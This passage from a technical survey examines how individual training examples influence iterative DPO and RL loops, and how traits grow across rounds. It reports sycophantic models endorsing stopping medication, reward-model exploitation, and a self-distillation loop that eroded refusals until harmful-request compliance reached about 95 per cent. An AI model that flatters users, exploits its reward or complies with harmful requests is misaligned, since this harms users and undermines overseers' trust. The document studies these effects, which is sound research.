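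### How large can the sampling effect be?

Setting $B$ to zero leaves a cheaper version, RL-IF-opt. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can leave out. Over $h$ rounds after the deletion, the difference between the full calculation and the cheaper one, relative to what the weights can carry forward, is at most

$$e^{\alpha}h^{\alpha} - 1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}$$

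$G$ is the largest gradient norm of any record, $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature of the loss, and $L$ is an upper bound on the mean squared norm of the log-probability gradients. The learning rate must fall in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the deletion, from $\eta_0/M$ to $\eta_0/(2M)$, then $\eta_0/(3M)$, and so on. The product $\eta_0\Lambda$ must also be less than 1.

| Rounds after the deletion | Limit at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Limit at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
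|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 4.21 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the theorem limits the sampling effect to 30 per cent of the optimization effect after five rounds, so leaving it out looks fairly safe. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is 2.7 times the optimization effect, so the theorem doesn't justify leaving the sampling effect out. Liu and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic, at about $\alpha(1 + \log h)$, but that approximation works only when the result is well below 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and five rounds, it gives 1.3, less than half the actual limit.

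The percentages can also understate the role of sampling. The theorem compares the sampling effect with the most that the weights could carry forward of *any* change, and they may carry forward much less of the change in question. If later training erases nearly all of that change, sampling could account for most of what is left even when $\alpha$ is small.

The conditions don't appear to hold in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They list one learning rate for each task, with no sign of the required decay. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they measured a curvature of about 2,400 and used a learning rate of 0.0001, with 20 passes through each round's data. Even with one gradient step per pass, $\eta_0\Lambda$ would be 4.8. If the sampling effect is small on Ant, the theorem doesn't explain why.

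### Does it predict what retraining does?

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by retraining with regenerated data. They trained Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, for two consecutive rounds. For each of 100 random groups of 4,096 records, they retrained 32 times without the group and let the altered policy collect new data each time. They report linear datamodeling scores, which measure how well the summed attribution scores rank the outcomes.

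| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.192 | 0.218 |

This suggests that regenerating the data does not always ruin attribution. The version without the sampling effect assumes that later data stay fixed, but it still had some predictive value for runs in which they changed. Adding the sampling effect made almost no difference.

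With only two rounds, though, removing a record has little opportunity to change later data. Removing a first-round record can change only one further batch, and removing a second-round record can't change any. The test also shows only that the estimated sampling effect didn't improve the ranking, not how large the true effect was. Comparing retraining on frozen data with retraining on regenerated data would measure this more directly.

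Scores near 0.2 are also low, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ranks. Random differences between retrainings lower the score somewhat, but by the formula that Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse derived, the variance of this noise would have to be about 770 times that of the signal to reduce a perfect method's score to 0.2. They estimated this ratio at 3.43 for an image classifier.

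A mismatch between the formula and the optimizer probably explains part of the gap. RL-IF assumes stochastic gradient descent, but the Ant and HalfCheetah experiments used Adam, a close relative of AdamW. When Deng and colleagues tested the gradient-descent formula on Llama 3.2-1B, trained with AdamW on fixed data, its correlations with the true effects were only 0.16 to 0.33. They removed single examples instead of large groups, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a score of 0.2 can clearly occur without regenerated data. The size of the deletions probably also contributed to the gap. RL-IF extrapolates from an infinitesimal change, but 4,096 records is as many as a whole round collects at the settings Liu and colleagues list for these robots.

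In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the later data fixed and removed single records. RL-IF's estimates correlated strongly with the true effects, and the correlation fell only slowly as the number of rounds rose from one to five. TracIn did well for one round but failed to capture effects over longer periods. So some of RL-IF's advantage comes from tracking the weights properly, which is useful whether or not the data change.

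The sampling effect did seem to matter in FrozenLake, the grid game. Liu and colleagues removed single records, followed the effects for two rounds with regenerated data, and used 256 retraining runs to estimate them. The correlation was 0.69 when they included the sampling effect and 0.46 when they left it out, slightly worse than TracIn's 0.54. The standard errors on the two lower figures are about 0.16, so the improvement is far from certain. A plausible reason for it is that FrozenLake had a learning rate 50 times higher than Ant's and a curvature nearly 2,000 times lower. By Liu and colleagues' rough measure, the sampling effect should matter about 18,000 times as much in FrozenLake.

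Earlier work on a related calculation also found that leaving out sampling could give misleading results. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) tuned an agent's learning rates by differentiating through its training. In a small problem where they could compute the right answer, an estimate without the sampling term moved the learning rates away from the best nearby values, while an estimate with the term converged on them. But the complete estimate had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the simplest one, which ignored sampling and covered only one update ahead.

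In Vuorio and colleagues' version, the noise grows with the number of records per round, because the term involves the probability of the whole batch. This would be a concern in DPO rounds with 20,000 pairs. RL-IF instead pairs each record's gradient with that record's own log-probability and averages the results, so a larger batch should make its estimate of $B$ more accurate.

### Using the scores to filter data

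RL-IF also has a practical use, in a filtering method that Liu and colleagues call RINSE:

1. Train normally for up to five rounds, saving the data and the weights, and stop early if performance drops.
2. Score every record from those rounds against the last policy, leaving out the sampling effect.
3. Discard some of the records with negative scores, starting with the lowest.
4. Go back to the weights from before the first of those rounds and train again on the records that remain.

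The resulting policy then starts the next group of rounds. Across six control tasks, RINSE needed about 43 per cent less data on average than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. It needed less data than Hu and colleagues' one-round filter on all six tasks, and less time on five. On Ant, its best reward was 1,643, compared with 862 for the one-round filter and 734 for ordinary training.

The extra scoring and training made each round take 62 to 128 per cent longer. On most tasks the faster learning made up for this, but training on Ant and FrozenLake took slightly longer overall than with ordinary PPO. Looking more than about five rounds ahead did not help further, and very long windows could make the selection slightly worse.

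RINSE's second pass reuses the saved records, so the relevant quantity is the frozen-data effect, which a score without the sampling effect estimates. RINSE's success is good evidence that following influence through several rounds of recorded data is worthwhile, but much weaker evidence that doing so can predict what would happen if the loop ran again and produced new data.

The same reservation applies to the experiment closest to preference optimization, in which Liu and colleagues made GPT-Neo 2.7B less toxic. In each of 300 rounds, the model completed 64 prompts and a hate-speech classifier scored its replies. RINSE looked two rounds ahead. For the test, the model continued 200 toxic Wikipedia comments and a different classifier scored the replies. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter, even though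 each of its steps took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

The model didn't seem to achieve this by writing worse text. At the same level of toxicity, its replies were more varied than those of the ordinarily trained model and easier for another language model to predict. No retraining test measured how accurate the individual scores were for the language model, so the result is stronger evidence that the filter works than for any particular explanation of where the toxicity came from.

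### Would it work for iterative DPO?

Dong and colleagues' version of iterative DPO looks like the best candidate, because it carries the weights forward while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed. The optimization and sampling effects are then the only routes between rounds, and RL-IF covers both. The DPO loss is also smooth, which suits the method. (Liu and colleagues avoided the standard PPO objective because it has abrupt changes of slope.)

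But a DPO round has many more gradient steps. GPT-Neo took 32 per round, whereas two passes through 20,000 pairs in batches of 128, as in Dong and colleagues' recipe, take about 312. A developer would have to save the weights at every step, which for three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter model would take around 15 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

Long rounds also weaken the theory. The limit on the sampling effect in a single round grows with the number of steps $M$, roughly in proportion at first and then much faster. Going from 32 to 312 steps makes it about ten times as large if the learning rate times the curvature is 0.0001, and more than 900 times as large if that product is 0.01. Having fewer rounds helps because the data change less often, but each round then involves much more training. Errors in the linear approximation for the weights also accumulate over more steps.

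Developers may use shorter rounds anyway, because they can improve training. With the total amount of data fixed, *AIPO* (2024) found that more rounds with less data in each gave better and more stable results. The gains became marginal as the rounds got smaller, and the paper settled on 20,000 pairs per round, so DPO rounds may stay much larger than those Liu and colleagues tested.

Choosing the best and worst of many replies changes the sampling effect. Suppose 10 per cent of replies are flattering, the judge always prefers flattery, and each pair consists of the best and worst of 16 replies. The chosen reply is flattering and the rejected one frank in 81 per cent of pairs, because one flattering reply out of 16 is enough. Raising the log-odds of flattery by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises the share of such pairs by $0.30\epsilon$. With a single reply per prompt, the share of flattering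 replies would rise by only $0.09\epsilon$.

The contrast is greater for rare traits. At a flattery rate of 1 per cent, selecting from 16 replies makes the data almost 14 times as sensitive to a change in the policy. Experiments in which the model trains on everything it writes could therefore understate how much sampling matters in best-against-worst DPO.

RL-IF's formula would also give the wrong answer if a developer applied it only to the two responses in the finished pair. In the example with 10 per cent flattery, using the log-probability gradients of only those two responses gives $0.65\epsilon$ instead of $0.30\epsilon$. The correct calculation needs all 16 responses. The sum of 16 independent gradients is typically four times as long as one gradient. If nothing else changed, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 would become 0.4, and the limit after three rounds would rise from 0.23 to 1.3.

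### A moving reference model and a changing judge

When the reference model is refreshed, an early record can also influence later training through that model, which RL-IF doesn't account for. The gap exists even in Liu and colleagues' control experiments, where the objective penalizes departure from the policy at the start of each round. Deleting an early record would change that policy and therefore the penalty, but the recursion has no term for this.

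For DPO, the missing term is easy to derive. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one's, and let $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. Differentiating a training step with respect to the reference model's weights gives

$$R = \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \beta^2\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,\delta\,\delta_{\text{ref}}^{\top}$$

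If the reference is the policy from the start of the round, each step adds $R\,d_0$ to the change. This term is simpler to compute than $B$ because it involves no sampling.

Leaving it out could cause a large error. The part of $A$ that shrinks an early change is the same expression with a minus sign and with $\delta$ in place of $\delta_{\text{ref}}$. When a round begins with the policy as its own reference, $\delta$ and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ are equal and the two expressions cancel.

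In a log-linear policy, the margin depends only on the difference between the policy's weights and the reference model's weights. If an early change shifts both by the same amount, every training step on a given set of pairs stays the same, and the whole change survives the round. A calculation with $A$ alone could give the false impression that training had erased nearly all of it. This won't hold exactly for a neural network, but an optimization-only score would still tend to understate early influence.

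Tracing influence through a judge that changes between rounds requires another term. The classifier that scored GPT-Neo's replies never changed, so the experiment doesn't measure the labelling effect. Liu and colleagues' derivation could presumably handle a judge that gives probabilistic labels by including the gradients of the labels' log-probabilities, but this wouldn't work for DICE, which ranks replies by implicit rewards.

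### When every round starts over

An optimization-only score is most useful when the weights carry a lot from one round to the next. Results from continual training suggest that they can. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), a version of iterative DPO for reasoning problems, raised a model's accuracy from 55.6 per cent to 73.1, 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 per cent over four rounds. The paper attributes the later gains to starting each round from the previous model as well as to the additional pairs.

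The weights can also carry mistakes from one round to the next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small language models with PPO for four rounds, retraining the reward model each round on fresh labels for the latest policy's responses. Policies that restarted from the same fine-tuned model every round were robust, but restarting limited how much they could improve. Policies that started from the previous round's weights, or from a blend of old and new weights, often failed to recover if they had learned to exploit the reward model early on, even with new data and a better reward model.

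Restarted training closes this route. If the judge and the reference model are also fixed, the only thing in round $t+1$ that depends on the previous policy is the set of responses it wrote. A change $\Delta_t$ in that policy then leads to

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \sum_{q=1}^{M} \big(A_M A_{M-1}\cdots A_{q+1}\big)\,B_q\,\Delta_t$$

Here $A_q$ and $B_q$ belong to step $q$ of the new round. The altered and original runs start the round with the same weights, so no term consists of $A$ matrices alone. At each step, $B_q$ adds the difference caused by the changed data, and the remaining $A$ matrices carry that difference to the end of the round. If every $B_q$ is zero, the sum is zero.

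RL-IF-opt would therefore give a score of zero to every pair used only in an earlier round, however much that pair affected what the model wrote afterwards. Liu and colleagues' theorem can't bound the error, because it measures the sampling effect relative to the optimization effect, which no longer exists for these pairs.

The toy model of flattery gives a sense of how much is missing. In continual training, each round multiplied an early change in log-odds by $1 + k\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Restarting removes the 1, which represented the weights' contribution. With $k = 4$ and a starting rate of 10 per cent, about 34 per cent of a change made in round one is left after round two, and 12 per cent after round three. The influence fades quickly in this case, so zero is a poor estimate of it in round two but improves with each round.

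Influence through the data alone can also last much longer. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* includes a loop in which every round restarts from the original model and fine-tunes it on text that the previous round's model wrote. A small set of examples gave the first model a mystical, effusive tone, and no later round used those examples. With enough data, the tone persisted for at least 20 rounds. This shows that an influence can survive even when the optimization effect between rounds is exactly zero. However, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates the text, so it doesn't show that DPO would preserve the trait equally well.

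Some restarted loops keep old pairs in the training data, as Xu and colleagues did with their human-labelled pairs. An optimization-only score for one of those pairs wouldn't be zero, because the pair still has a gradient in the last round. But the score would measure only that last use, not the pair's influence on the newer pairs.

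## Do traits grow, persist or fade when the loop is repeated?

In the toy model of flattery, an early change can grow or fade depending on the numbers put in, so the question needs experiments on real models. The main one is *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, by Zephaniah Roe and colleagues. They gave language models a trait, trained them round after round on text that the previous round's model had written, and measured the trait each time. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

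### Seven traits and a 15-point rule

The seven traits were bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), luckiness (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, taught with examples of risky financial advice. In a seed round, the researchers trained the initial model on a small set of examples showing one trait. After that, the models generated all the new training text.

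GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, rating trait strength and coherence separately out of 100. Roe and colleagues call it *amplification* if the trait score in any round from the fourth onwards is at least 15 points above the seeded model's score. A falling score is *decay*, and a roughly constant one is *maintenance*. They chose 15 points to avoid mistaking scoring noise for amplification, but with so few questions the threshold is fairly easy to reach. If two answers rise from the lowest trait score to the highest and the other ten stay the same, the average rises by 16.5 points.

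The DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the seed round, the chosen responses were 100 examples of the trait, and the rejected responses were the initial model's answers to the same prompts. In every later round, the latest checkpoint wrote the chosen responses, while the initial model still wrote the rejected ones. Each round had 40 to 160 pairs. This setup is a simplified version of a company repeatedly training on the preferences of users who always prefer its newest model.

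### Continual and restarted DPO

With continual training, luckiness rose in every run of the main sweep that had at least 80 pairs per round, and in some it reached an extreme. Bliss also rose strongly and misanthropy moderately, but misalignment hardly changed. The size of the rise depended on $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate, but a rise appeared across a wide range of these settings.

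Trait scores were close to the initial model's after the seed round and climbed only later. This matters for attribution because anyone who measured the scores straight after the seed round would have concluded that the 100 seed pairs had done almost nothing. A finer measure, such as the log-probability of a typical "lucky" reply, might have detected the change earlier.

Restarting every round from the initial model mostly stopped the traits from growing. Neither luckiness nor misanthropy rose significantly in the standard restarted runs. Roe and colleagues then tried other settings to produce a rise. They report one success, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, but the score stopped rising after the second round. Much higher learning rates mainly made the models incoherent.

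They ran similar loops with ordinary fine-tuning, which has no rejected responses to move away from.

| Training in each round | Restarted from the initial model | Continued from the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No clear rise, with one exception | Strong rise for luckiness and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |
| Fine-tuning on chat responses | Rare rises that were hard to repeat | Hopelessness rose in a few settings, much as it did with restarts |
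| Fine-tuning on documents | 12 rises in 270 runs | No rise |

The right-hand column suggests that carrying the weights forward isn't enough to make a trait grow, since continual fine-tuning on documents produced no amplification. DPO adds a comparison with an older model, which pushes the policy further in the same direction each round.

### Why the newest model's lead widens

A small change to the toy model shows how this works. Let $p_0$ be the share of the initial model's responses that have the trait, and $p$ the share of the latest model's. Training on a pair reinforces the trait if only the chosen response has it, which happens with probability $p(1-p_0)$. It weakens the trait if only the rejected response has it, which happens with probability $p_0(1-p)$. The difference between these probabilities is $p - p_0$, so suppose each round adds $k(p-p_0)$ to the log-odds of the trait.

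The table shows the percentage of responses with the trait for $k = 10$ and $p_0 = 10$ per cent, assuming that the seed round raised the log-odds by 0.2.

| Rounds after the seed round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, initial model writes the rejected responses | 11.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 40.4 | 93.4 | 100 |
| Continual, a recent model writes the rejected responses | 11.9 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 21.6 | 30.1 | 50.4 |
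| Restarted each round | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

In the top row, a difference of two percentage points grows to saturation within five rounds, after a slow start like the one in the real experiment. Each round nearly doubles a small change in log-odds, because the weights keep the existing change and training on the new pairs adds 0.9 times as much again. When each round restarts from the initial weights, the existing change is lost and only the 0.9 is added, so the trait slowly fades.

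Restarting doesn't guarantee this. With $k = 20$, the new pairs alone would multiply a small change by 1.8, so the change would grow even in a restarted loop. That fits the exception, where each round trained harder on more data, although in the toy version the change would keep growing past the second round.

The middle row corresponds to a variant that Roe and colleagues also ran, in which the rejected responses came from a checkpoint one round older than the one that wrote the chosen responses. Luckiness still rose reliably. They expect a trait to grow whenever the model writing the rejected responses shows less of it than the model writing the chosen ones, even if the difference is too small to appear in the scores.

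The design is somewhat less artificial than it looks, because the implicit reward in DICE also favours responses that the last round made more likely. But most iterative DPO uses a judge that compares the two responses and can choose the one closer to the older model's style.

Roe and colleagues' loop has no such judge. The newest model's response always wins, so the design fixes the direction of the pressure. Training will strengthen any consistent difference between the two models, including differences that nobody intended. The experiment therefore shows what continual DPO does under steady pressure in one direction, but not how often real judges apply such pressure or whether they would stop when a trait became annoying. Roe and colleagues accept that users might turn against an extreme version of a trait.

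The comparison with fine-tuning is also a little uneven. In DPO, the seeded model had barely learned the trait, so its score had plenty of room to rise, whereas many of the fine-tuning runs started from a model that already showed the trait clearly. Some of the apparent amplification in DPO could be the model still learning in later rounds what it had only begun to learn in the seed round. All the main DPO runs used 100 seed pairs, so they can't be used to determine how the final trait depends on the number of seed pairs, let alone on any individual pair.

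### Fine-tuning, and runs that wouldn't repeat

Whether traits grew in the fine-tuning loops depended on oddly specific amounts of data. Luckiness rose with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated responses per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Bliss stayed about level when the model wrote 250 or 1,000 responses per round, and more data never made it grow steadily. Similarly, in the document loop, bliss and misalignment rose in Qwen3-32B with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

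The difference between the runs with 24 and 26 seed examples is very weak evidence that the two extra examples stopped luckiness from growing. Roe and colleagues repeated several of the runs that had amplified a trait, changing only the random seeds. In one test they kept the seeded model and redid the later sampling and training. Luckiness then rose in 0 of 10 repeats, sycophancy in 5 of 10 and hopelessness in 8 of 10. New random numbers can therefore remove the rise in luckiness without any change to the data.

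The full set of repeats shows how much depended on a single trait.

| Trait | Seeded model kept | Seeded model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| All other traits tested | 7 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Retraining the seeded model with a new random seed almost always prevented amplification, even for hopelessness. Part of the reason is how Roe and colleagues chose the size of the seed set. They searched for the smallest number of examples that pushed the trait score past thresholds such as 5, 20 and 40 per cent. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the score from the 5 per cent threshold to the 40 per cent threshold, and two more examples raised it past 80 per cent. When so few examples change the score this much, a retrained model can easily end up without the trait, which leaves nothing to amplify.

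For hopelessness, the outcome depended heavily on the particular seeded model, and training on the same data didn't reliably produce another like it. A seed example could therefore have a large effect in one run but an average effect close to zero over many runs. Researchers who report an attribution score need to state which of these effects it estimates.

The repeated tests all used fine-tuning. Continual DPO was much less sensitive to small changes in settings, which is somewhat reassuring, but Roe and colleagues report no equivalent table of reseeded DPO runs.

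Reusing random numbers can also make a trait grow. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly trained small language models on their own text. They found that vLLM, a program for running language models, can give every prompt in a batch the same sequence of random draws if the user sets one seed. Reusing that seed favours the same words at the same positions in every round. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. Changing the shared seed each round kept the share at 0.95.

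In the run that reused its seed, one phrase appeared in just two texts in the first round but later spread to virtually every response. Blaming those two texts alone would miss the role of the reused seed, because in a run that began from the same seed but then changed it, no phrase reached 8 per cent of responses. By the third round the repetition was partly in the weights, since the phrase still opened 46 per cent of responses when Liu and Han gave every prompt its own seed.

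They didn't study DPO or examine Roe and colleagues' runs, and the effect disappeared at a lower sampling temperature. But the result is a good reason to check how a loop handles its random seeds before attributing a trait's growth to an early example.

### What amplification does to the writing

Roe and colleagues think amplification is naturally limited, because models whose traits grow often stop writing sensibly. In fine-tuning, the luckiest model scored close to the maximum, but its answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis. Hopeless models apologized over and over or repeated the prompt. Such models would be easy to notice and of little use.

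The limit on trait growth was weaker in continual DPO. Coherence scores stayed fairly high as the traits grew, although the average sentence became very short by the fourth round. The blissful model wrote line after line of brief, soothing statements. The estimated number of plausible next words at each point in a response rose along with luckiness, so the model wasn't just repeating one lucky answer. This number fell sharply in three runs with many pairs per round and weak penalties for diverging from the reference model, and coherence dropped in the same runs.

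Loss of coherence may not limit every trait. When sycophancy grew under fine-tuning, the answers became formulaic but stayed fluent. They praised people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A user who wanted encouragement might see nothing wrong with them, so relying on bad writing as a warning sign seems risky.

The experiments were also small. Their prompts were single questions, often about personal problems. Roe and colleagues chose them partly because such questions leave room for a trait to appear, and think this made amplification more likely. Each round had at most a few hundred DPO pairs, compared with 20,000 in the recipe Dong and colleagues used, and the only model families were Qwen3 and Llama 3. Twelve questions cover only a small part of the ways sycophancy or misalignment could appear. The contrast between continual and restarted DPO is probably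 more reliable than any particular score.

### Length under a real judge

Response length gives evidence from loops where a judge does choose the winners. *AIPO* compared several ways of making preference pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. After one round of DPO on responses from other models, the model's answers averaged 1,664 characters. When PairRM, a fixed reward model, relabelled those responses, the average was similar, at 1,623. When the model wrote the responses itself and PairRM ranked them, the average rose to 2,198. The increase seems to have come from using the model's own responses rather than from the change of judge alone.

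Further rounds improved benchmark results but made the length problem worse. The paper attributes the worsening partly to the extra training steps in those rounds, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the loop itself. The problem was generally smaller with stronger base models, though the researchers don't know which part of pre-training was responsible.

DPO may work poorly on pairs a model has written for itself. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the chosen and rejected responses scored 0.86 when the model wrote both and 0.64 when they came from other models. A judge has little basis for choosing between two answers that similar, but the DPO loss still trains the model to favour the chosen one.

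Their remedy changes the margin so that a pair counts for less when the reference model disagrees with the judge. If $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, the weight at the start of a round becomes $\beta\,\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}})$ instead of $\beta/2$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Each token adds about −0.27 to a response's log-probability for this model, so a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one would have an $s_{\text{ref}}$ of about −27. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.2, the pair's weight would fall by about a quarter. The change gave better results at the same response length, but an attribution formula built for ordinary DPO would give such pairs the wrong weights.

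*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports newer round-by-round measurements from four rounds of self-rewarding DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, with the current policy as the judge.

| Model | Average length on AlpacaEval 2 (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,324 | 6.0% |
| After round 1 | 1,567 | 11.0% |
| After round 2 | 1,789 | 15.7% |
| After round 3 | 1,865 | 17.1% |
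| After round 4 | 1,882 | 19.7% |

Length grew by 243 characters in the first round and by only 17 in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the same models' answers were not longer after four rounds than before DPO. So whether length grew depends on which questions the models answer.

The slowdown may be partly because chosen and rejected responses became more alike. The gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank ninefold over the rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the DPO gradient disappears as the model's internal representations of the two responses converge. They call this a collapse of training, which seems too strong because the win rate was still rising in the fourth round.

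The two papers draw nearly opposite conclusions from similar pairs. Wang and colleagues expect the gradient to vanish, while *AIPO* suggests that it is too large for pairs with so little real difference. Both could be partly right. When two responses share almost all their content, most of the gradient cancels, and the rest comes from whatever still differs, such as length. The remaining gradient is small, but it can add up over thousands of pairs if its direction is consistent.

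Wang and colleagues also tested a way to keep the chosen and rejected responses different. The initial model wrote seven extra responses to each prompt, and the rejected response was the lowest-scoring of these and the current model's seven. The final win rate rose from 19.7 to 29.1 per cent. In the first round, the current model is the initial model, so the method only enlarged the pool of responses, and the gain was 0.6 percentage points. Most of the later improvement therefore probably came from using an older model. This supports Roe and colleagues' explanation of continual DPO, because an old source of rejected responses preserves a contrast that would otherwise shrink. In this case, preserving the contrast improved the answers because a judge was choosing them.

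SPIN, another method in the same comparison, reverses the direction by always choosing fixed answers from a dataset and rejecting the current model's own answers. Average length followed a very different pattern, alternately rising and falling, from 1,324 characters to 1,712, then 1,150, 1,705 and 1,404. A plausible explanation is that each round overcorrected for the previous one. If so, an example that made answers longer in round one could appear to make them shorter in round two.

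### Growth without a seeded trait

A trait can also grow when no seed data contain it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a continual loop that doesn't use preference pairs. The model answers a prompt with a short cue added, such as the word "Excellent". Training then makes its behaviour without the cue more like its behaviour with the cue, and the updated model is used for the next step.

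The researchers used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the original models handled safely. On a separate set of harmful requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31 to 97 per cent, and Phi-4 14B's from 26 to 94 per cent. These are peaks, because the researchers picked the best-scoring point in training and excluded models that had begun to write nonsense. Compliance did not rise this way with a cue telling the model not to help, or with a random set of harmless prompts. It did with harmless prompts that the researchers selected using a gradient-based score.

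Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and found a larger effect in bigger models. They suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of a reply, where refusals usually begin, and that repetition enlarges the change. As in continual DPO, each step starts from the previous step's weights and pushes them in a similar way. Searching for a harmful example that started the effect would fail here because the first responses were all safe.

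Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for growth after deployment, because people may keep preferring answers that agree with them, but they didn't include it in their DPO experiments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that biased labels can teach a reward model to favour agreement over correctness, and that the size of this bias predicted which way the policy moved. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared checkpoints from several models' training and found that sycophancy came mainly from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, while preference training played a secondary role. Those models went through a standard sequence of stages, not many rounds of the same loop, and an effect that is small in one round could still accumulate.

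OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in deployed models, in which ChatGPT models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

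The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. Model-written answers containing the words had also entered the data for later fine-tuning, which OpenAI describes as a feedback loop. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI didn't report retraining a model with only the reward or only the reused answers removed, so we don't know how much of the growth came from each.

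## How do the judge and its training examples shape every later round?

The reward that OpenAI designed for its "Nerdy" personality tended to favour creature words in whatever responses it scored. A judge in iterative DPO works the same way. The Canberra pair may appear only in round one, but a reward model that learned to favour bulleted lists will apply that preference to every batch it labels. The reward model's training examples can therefore keep influencing the policy after all the round-one pairs are gone.

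### From a judge's example to the policy

Suppose the judge is a reward model $r_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, trained on $n$ preference pairs of its own. One of those pairs, $z$, affects the policy by changing the judge's weights, which changes how the judge labels some responses. The policy then trains on those labels.

For the first link, from a training example $z$ to the judge's weights, an ordinary influence function estimates that removing $z$ shifts the weights by about $\Delta\phi = \frac{1}{n}H_\phi^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\phi)$, where $H_\phi$ is the Hessian of the judge's loss.

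For the second link, let $g = r_\phi(y_1) - r_\phi(y_2)$ be the gap between the scores of two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the judge samples its label from the Bradley–Terry model, it prefers $y_1$ with probability $p = \sigma(g)$. The shift $\Delta\phi$ in the judge's weights changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\nabla_\phi g\cdot\Delta\phi$.

The third link follows from the DPO gradient. Let $m$ be the policy's margin for $y_1$ over $y_2$, and $\delta$ the gradient of $y_1$'s log-probability minus that of $y_2$'s. Averaged over the two possible labels, the pair pushes the policy's weights by

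$$\beta\,\big(p - \sigma(m)\big)\,\delta$$

The push stops when the policy's margin matches the judge's gap. With a definite label, $p$ is 1 or 0, so switching the label changes the push by exactly $\beta\delta$, whatever the margin. A changed judge can therefore do a lot of damage by mislabelling pairs that the policy has already learned, even though deleting those pairs would have little effect. At a margin of 3 and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the Canberra pair has a weight of only 0.005. If a changed judge labelled "Sydney" as the better answer, the pair would push towards Sydney with a weight of 0.095.

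Adding up the three links gives the judge's contribution to one round. If $J_t$ stands for all the routes by which a change in the policy reaches the next round, and $C_t$ for the effect of the judge's weights on that round's training, then

$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx J_t\,\Delta_t + C_t\,\Delta\phi$$

A pair used to train the policy in round one enters this equation once, while an example that trained a fixed judge enters it every round. Suppose each round preserves 70 per cent of an existing change in the policy, and that the pair and the judge's example each add one unit whenever they enter. After five rounds, the pair's remaining effect is 0.24 units, while the judge's example has an effect of 2.8. Restarting the policy each round doesn't remove the judge's contribution, because the same judge labels the final round's data.

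### What multi-stage influence functions offer

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) worked out a closely related chain in *Multi-Stage Influence Function* to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions to the data from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large dataset. In their simpler case, fine-tuning keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains new weights on top of them. Removing a pretraining example changes the pretrained weights, which in turn changes the best values for the new ones.

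A fixed judge fits this description, since its weights stay the same while the policy's weights adapt to them. Substituting the DPO loss with probabilistic labels gives the effect of removing a judge's example on a policy trained to its optimum on $N$ pairs:

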